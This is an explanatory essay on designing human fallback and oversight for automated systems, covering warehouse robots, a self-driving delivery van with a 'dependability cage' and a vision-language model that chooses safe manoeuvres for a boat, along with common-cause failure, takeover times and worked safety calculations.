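Making trials independent can be as hard as running enough of them. A driver who has once hit a rubbish bag on a test track will be watching for the next one, so 29 trials with the same driver aren't 29 independent surprises. Testing 29 different drivers avoids this, but then the result applies to drivers in general and may hide a few who miss nearly everything. If a supervisor is attentive in the morning and distracted at night, 29 successes in the morning are no evidence about the night shift.

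The most serious limit is that testers can plant only the faults they have thought of. Suppose that half of the real hazards resemble the planted faults and that the person catches 90 per cent of those. If nothing is known about the other half, the overall detection rate could be anywhere from 45 to 95 per cent. More trials with the same kinds of fault would not narrow that range much. The true share of hazards that resemble the planted faults is also unknown, because measuring it would require a list of the hazards that nobody has foreseen.

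Better test design can reduce this problem. Hodge and colleagues say that machine-learning models should be tested by people independent of the developers, and that test data should be kept separate from training data. The same principle works for testing people. If the training slides show a bent rack, the test should use a different hazard, chosen by someone who didn't write the slides. Past accidents at other companies are a good source of test hazards because they surprised somebody at the time. Even so, these tests cover only surprises that somebody could imagine or remember, so success in them is only partial evidence that a person would catch a new one.

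### When the person and the machine fail together

Layer-of-protection analysis multiplies failure probabilities, which is correct only if the protections fail independently. For a machine and a person, the chance that both miss a hazard is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{machine misses})\times P(\text{person misses}\mid\text{machine misses}).$$

Suppose the machine misses one hazard in 100 and the person, tested separately, misses one in ten. If their misses were independent, both would miss one hazard in 1,000. But if a fifth of the machine's misses come from a dirty camera whose picture the person also relies on, the person misses all of those and a tenth of the rest. The person then misses 28 per cent of the hazards that the machine misses, and both miss 2.8 hazards in 1,000.

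At Buncefield, the petrol level gauge stuck and a separate high-level switch failed. Control room staff saw a level that had stopped rising, and the alarms that relied on the gauge stayed silent. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* therefore rules out credit for an alarm from a gauge whose failure started the event. The operator also can't count on closing a valve if that valve's failure to close caused the overflow.

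IEC 61511 also limits credit for shared equipment. ISA (2016), an association of automation engineers, discusses a team that had claimed a factor of 10 for a plant's control system and wanted another 10 for an alarm that ran through it, because the alarm used different sensors. ISA cautions that the alarm layer also has a human element, and that a total of 100 might be the most to recommend. For control systems that don't meet the full standard, Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports that the second edition allows at most two protection layers and a total factor of 100. According to Primatech, only one layer is allowed if such a system started the event.

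Separate sensors don't help if the person and the machine share a display or an assumption. A remote supervisor who sees only the software's labels will inherit its mistakes. If the designers and the supervisor both believe racks don't bend, a second camera won't help much. A supervisor can also become less independent over time, learning from months of good results to accept whatever the machine decides.

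The same person may also fail at two jobs in succession. A supervisor who missed the sagging shelf because they misunderstood the alarm panel may well misuse the same panel after the collapse. THERP, a method for estimating human error that Swain and Guttmann developed for American nuclear plants in the 1980s, adjusts for this with five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. If someone who normally fails at a task one time in ten has just failed at a previous task, THERP raises the figure to 14.5 per cent for low dependence, 23 per cent for moderate, 55 per cent for high and 100 per cent for complete. Analysts choose the level by judgement, and their choice can change the result far more than another month of testing.

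Testers can measure some of this dependence directly by planting faults in the part of the system that the person and the machine share. In a simulator, for example, they could freeze a gauge, or make the perception software label a crouching worker as a pallet on the supervisor's screen. The results give the person's miss rate when the machine has already failed, which is the number to use in the multiplication.

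## How should a human fallback be designed?

A safety case can't make up for a design that relies on a person doing more than they can. If a supervisor has half a second to notice a skid, they will miss it no matter how much the system is tested. The designer has to decide in advance which jobs to give to people, which to automation and which to both.

A designer can list the harms a machine can do, even though nobody can list every hazard that a model leaves out. A warehouse robot, for example, can hit someone, drop a load on them, catch fire or send goods to the wrong place. The list stays short however many causes there are. For each harm, the designer assumes that the shield has detected nothing, then takes four steps.

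1. Estimate the time budget for several possible causes, and plan for the shortest credible one.
2. Decide whether the harm is complete at once or accumulates.
3. Measure how long people need to notice the hazard, understand it and act. If they need longer than the time budget, give detection to automation or change the machine so that there is more time.
4. Assign the other roles in the same way, and test each one separately.

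Takeover times measured on one kind of machine don't carry over to another. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a study of drivers, cites an average of 2.5 to 3 seconds to take over an automated car. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which operators of automated inland vessels needed more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. Software can also use up the operator's time. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers remotely operated ships, describes an option in which the ship first tries to solve the problem itself within a fixed period. If that fails, the operator has only the remaining time to respond.

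| Case | Example | Before harm | After harm begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time budget, immediate harm | A robot skids towards a worker | Automation: low speed near people, brakes that react to any obstacle | People give first aid |
| Short time budget, accumulating harm | A robot's battery overheats and catches fire | Automation: a temperature cut-out | Both: sprinklers start at once, people evacuate and call the fire brigade |
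| Long time budget, immediate harm | A rack sags for 11 minutes before a robot loads it | Both: a person inspects, and the robot waits for the inspection | Both: automation halts the other robots, people rescue the injured |
| Long time budget, accumulating harm | Robots send more and more parcels to the wrong depot | Both: people check samples, automation limits how many parcels leave unchecked | People stop the line and sort by hand |

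A person's ability to detect hazards is most useful in the third case, because they have time to use it and nobody can undo the injury. In the first case, the designer should not claim any safety benefit from it. If nobody can estimate the time budget, the designer should assume it is short. In all four cases, people should do most of the diagnosis.

### Helping people to notice

People overseeing a robot need information that doesn't come from the robot's own software, such as unprocessed video from a ceiling camera. Some damage doesn't show up on any camera, so somebody also has to walk the aisles to look for it.

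An inspection works better when the worker has a task to do than when they only watch. For example, the worker can hold a gauge against the rack's upright and write down the reading instead of ticking a box marked "rack checked". The task has to involve the thing that might fail, unlike the joystick and fuel tasks in the gauge-monitoring experiments.

A robot's request for help should be an open question, such as "What is in front of the robot?", instead of a yes/no question like the one the taxi sent in Austin. After answering, the person can choose an action from a list, so no software has to interpret the answer. One of the options should be "I can't tell", which leaves the robot where it is. These steps take time, so this design suits a machine that is already waiting somewhere safe.

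Anyone who sees a hazard, including a packer, should be able to stop the machine without a manager's permission. Restarting should require more authority, because a mistaken restart can kill someone, while a needless stop usually only delays work by a few minutes. Managers should use the record of needless stops to improve the machines. If they use it to criticise staff, people will hesitate to stop a machine next time.

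### Limiting damage without waiting

An automated system should make itself less dangerous before it asks a person for help, because the person may respond slowly or wrongly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers, describes cars that slow down as they ask the driver to take over.

Lower speed helps even when nobody knows what is wrong. Suppose that a robot travels at 2 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. (These figures are invented, as are all others in this section that have no source.) Its stopping distance is

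$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{2^2}{2\times 2}=1\text{ metre},$$

or 3 metres on a waxed floor that gives a third of the grip. At half the speed, it stops within 0.75 metres even on the wax. If it does hit someone at that speed, it has a quarter of the energy.

A designer also needs more choices than "run" and "stop". *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) distinguishes three policies for a driverless car after a fault: normal driving, reduced driving, or only the manoeuvre needed to stop. The policy determines which equipment has to survive the fault. A car that must reach the next exit after losing a sensor needs more working parts than one that only has to stop. The warehouse robot could have modes for moving at half speed, carrying only light loads, and holding its load until someone comes. It should cut its power only once the load is on the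 floor.

Automatic mitigation should stay on even when a person is responsible, unlike the emergency braking that Uber restricted before the Tempe crash. It should also be simple where possible. For example, a rule to stay put after any impact would have prevented the Cruise taxi's pullover.

### Preparing for recovery and diagnosis

Manual recovery depends on tools that work without the failed system: hand trucks, a recent paper list of urgent orders, and a way to lower a robot's load without power. The staff normally on duty should practise using these tools, sometimes without warning.

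Drills should measure the time to safe manual control, which is longer than the time to a person's first action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines takeover time as ending with the driver's first conscious input, when the car may still be far from stable. In a warehouse, timing should continue until every robot is in a safe state and staff are moving goods by hand. The slowest drill is a better basis for planning than the average, because an accident may happen when a slower crew is on shift.

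Engineers can diagnose a failure only if the evidence survives it. The robot should continuously copy its records to a separate computer, where neither the robot nor a restart can overwrite them. Those records should include the shield's inputs, its list of permitted actions, and what the supervisor saw and did. The company should write the restart conditions before any accident, when nobody is under pressure to get deliveries moving. For instance, the conditions could require that a person has looked at the scene directly and that engineers have either explained the failure or blocked the whole class of action that led to it.

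### A delivery van with a dependability cage

Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025, *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*) built several of these measures into a self-driving delivery van. Its onboard safety software, called a *dependability cage*, computes a safe zone around the van from its speed and steering, and looks for obstacles there with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It also checks whether the camera image is sharp, because leaves or darkness can obscure its view. If the software detects an obstacle in the safe zone or the image isn't sharp, it triggers an emergency stop and alerts a remote operator.

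The van has four modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote manual driving and emergency stop. If a rubbish bin narrows the road, the operator can select limited autonomy, which reduces the required safety distance so the van can get past. The operator watches and can stop it. Once the van is through, it requests full autonomy again, but the operator must confirm that the problem is over. If the lens is covered, the operator asks the postman to clean it and checks the picture before letting the van continue.

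The researchers first tested the system on a one-eighth-scale model car, and then on a full-size electric vehicle on a test track in Brunswick, Germany. On the track, sunlight and the larger vehicle's different sensors produced false lidar points, so the researchers had to filter the data and adjust the safe zone. The cage then detected a stationary object as they drove towards it at 5 to 20 metres a second. It also detected a translucent bag over the camera.

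The paper places the request for an emergency stop 1 metre before impact, which is too late if taken literally. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 1.6 metres to stop from 5 metres a second, and 25 metres from 20 metres a second. The researchers may mean that the vehicle would have stopped a metre short, but they give no stopping distances. Their evaluation is entirely qualitative, with no rates of missed obstacles, false alarms or operator errors.

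They also used a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach, to verify the logic that switches between modes. The proof that the van stays safe during a transfer assumes negligible delays between the van and the operator, and between the sensors and the software. During a delay of 250 milliseconds, which is within the range robotaxi companies report, a vehicle moving at 20 metres a second travels 5 metres.

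The tests show that the cage can respond to the hazards it looks for, but not what happens when a hazard puts nothing solid in the safe zone and leaves the picture sharp. A hole in the road might return no lidar points from inside the zone, and neither check can interpret a police officer's signal. An operator watching live data from the van is supposed to be a second safeguard, but the researchers didn't test whether operators noticed anything the cage had missed. Aniculaesei and colleagues leave a monitor for unfamiliar situations to future work.

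### A boat that acts before the operator does

An emergency stop isn't always an option at sea, because the boat may be next to a fire. Christensen and colleagues' system, Semantic Lookout, therefore uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to choose a cautious manoeuvre after an alert, until a human takes control. Separate software marks up to 15 short, straight paths across open water on the camera image. The model selects one of these paths or selects holding position, and the boat moves at 1 knot, half its usual speed. If the model gives no valid answer, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator. The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time.

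The researchers tested the model on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. Another language model graded the descriptions of the hazard, its implications and a safe response. The fastest of the leading models scored 0.83 out of 1 in 5.7 seconds, while the slowest took about ten times as long, 59 seconds, and scored only 0.87.

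Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60 per cent of them accepted it. The table compares two simple rules with the best model, which took about 16 seconds and decided by a majority of three answers.

| Method | Choice acceptable to the raters | Choice among the raters' favourites |
|---|---|---|
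| Vision-language model | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always keep to starboard (right) | 50% | 13% |

The model did better than either rule, but the raters collectively accepted its choice in only 68 per cent of the 40 scenes. Because the sample is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 52 to 80 per cent. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choice moved the boat an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, though in at least one scene the boat ended up slightly closer.

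In the sea trial, a five-metre ferry prototype made five runs past a diver's flag. Each time, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and then an operator on shore took over and docked safely. Three of the five operators had never driven a boat. The trial shows that the whole sequence can run on a real vessel, but a researcher raised each alert by hand, so it didn't test whether the system would detect the flag. The study also assumes that the boat starts from rest. At its usual 2 knots, the boat would cover about 31 metres in 30 seconds, so it would need to slow down before the model had chosen a path.

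A separate monitor is meant to raise the alert. It has a vision-language model describe each image in a sentence and compares that sentence with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. In a test, it detected all ten artificial anomalies, but with so few cases, that result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. It also raised false alarms for about 4 per cent of ordinary images. At one image every one or two seconds, that would mean a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds if the errors were independent, but they would probably cluster because consecutive images are similar.

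The monitor and the path selector can also fail together. In the main test, models often mistook diver's flags and distant swimmers for buoys or background clutter. If a model describes a diver's flag as a buoy, the description looks ordinary and no alert follows. Even if another source raises an alert, the selector may make the same mistake. Christensen and colleagues state that their selector doesn't guarantee detection. The review of remote ship operation lists a case in which only the operator detects the problem, but the sea trial doesn't cover that case.

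Christensen and colleagues designed the system around a draft safety code for autonomous ships, which requires a ship to enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator when it leaves its permitted conditions. The International Maritime Organization adopted the code in May 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026). It took effect in July but is voluntary, and the organisation plans to make it binding in 2032. The code covers only cargo ships for now (Morgan, *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, 2026), so it wouldn't yet apply to the kind of passenger ferry that the test boat is a prototype for.

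### Designing the warehouse robot

For example, a shielded robot might be about to set its pallet on a bent rack, where a collapse could cause immediate harm. If the design relies on a patrolling worker to stop the robot within 11 minutes, a late patrol removes the protection without anyone noticing.

The robot can wait for the worker instead. The designer adds a rule to the shield that the robot may start lowering a heavy pallet onto a rack only if a worker has inspected that rack within the last nine minutes and recorded it as sound. If lowering takes a minute, any inspection that satisfies the rule took place at least a minute after the sag became visible. If the worker is late, the pallet is delayed. The shield needs only the time and result of the last inspection to enforce this rule, not a model of rack damage.

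The rule doesn't help if the worker overlooks the sag, or if a forklift hits the rack just after the inspection. The robot also lowers the pallet slowly, and lifts it off again if the shelf sinks more than a centimetre under the first tenth of the weight. This works whether the cause is a bent foot, a cracked floor or a badly fitted beam, as long as the shelf gives way gradually. If someone presses the stop button halfway through, the robot lifts the pallet clear and holds it.

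| Role | Automation | Person | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection before harm | Waits for a current inspection; lifts the pallet off a sinking shelf | Measures the upright and describes the rack's condition | 29 planted defects on ordinary shifts, none missed; separate tests with a shelf that sinks |
| Damage limitation | Lowers a pallet only when the area is clear; halts the other robots after a heavy impact | Reaches anyone hurt within 3 minutes and calls an ambulance | A surprise drop of a dummy load in a closed aisle; robots halt within 5 seconds |
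| Manual recovery | Prints the urgent orders every 15 minutes | Makes the aisle safe and moves the orders by hand truck | Five unannounced shutdowns; safe manual control within 20 minutes and all urgent orders out within 2½ hours each time |
| Post-incident diagnosis | Copies its records to a separate computer | Finds the cause and authorises the restart | A staged failure with a power cut; an engineer who didn't stage it finds the cause from the records |

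After a rack collapse, robots may carry light loads in other aisles once someone has inspected the racks there. They may place heavy loads again only after engineers have explained the collapse and checked every rack that could have the same damage.

The same procedure gives a different result for the waxed floor, where the time budget is zero and the human roles begin after the impact. Inspection during the skid can't help, so the robot tests its brakes in an empty aisle at the start of each shift and after cleaning, and drives at half speed near people.

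### Costs and new errors

If the robots place heavy pallets in 20 batches per shift and each inspection takes two minutes, the rule uses 40 minutes of a worker's time. If the robots wait three minutes per batch, they lose an hour in total. The company can reduce both times by grouping heavy pallets, but extending an inspection's validity to half an hour would defeat its purpose. Ferreira and Fallahi propose rejecting every design that fails the safety requirements before comparing the costs of the rest, which is the right order for such decisions. In their synthetic example, simply removing parts offered few safe savings. Moving or combining functions offered more, and the best design cut the modelled cost by about 5.6 per cent.

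The delivery van stops for every obstacle in its safe zone, even harmless ones. Aniculaesei and colleagues want a later version to switch straight to limited autonomy and steer around the obstacle while the operator watches. That would reduce the number of stops, but it would also remove the pause in which the operator can work out what is happening.

Staffing needs are hard to estimate. Christensen and colleagues cite a study in which operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control in city navigation, measures how often people take over and the share of time they are in control. In its simulated tests, when takeovers lasted longer, there were fewer of them, but people spent more time in control overall. A company that counts only takeovers could therefore believe that it needs fewer staff when it needs more.

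Each handover can also introduce a new error. If one in 200 goes wrong and a fleet makes 20 a day, it will have a bad handover every ten days on average, which may be far more often than the hazard that handovers are meant to prevent. The operator of the delivery van might reduce the safety distance for a bin and then fail to notice a child behind it. In the maritime study, operators had to divide their attention between the map and the camera view, and the researchers concluded that the screen should always show who is in control.

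Even the boat's joystick passes through a stage in which both are. The force on the boat is

$$\tau=(1-\alpha)\,\tau_m+(0.5+0.5\alpha)\,\tau_h,$$

where $\tau_m$ is the automation's command, $\tau_h$ is the operator's, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 while the operator holds the joystick. If the automation pushes left and the operator pushes right equally hard, the boat still gets a net push to the left until $\alpha$ reaches one third. The researchers chose this blend for a smooth transition, and at 1 knot it probably does little harm. On a faster vessel, an operator who felt no response might conclude that the joystick had failed.
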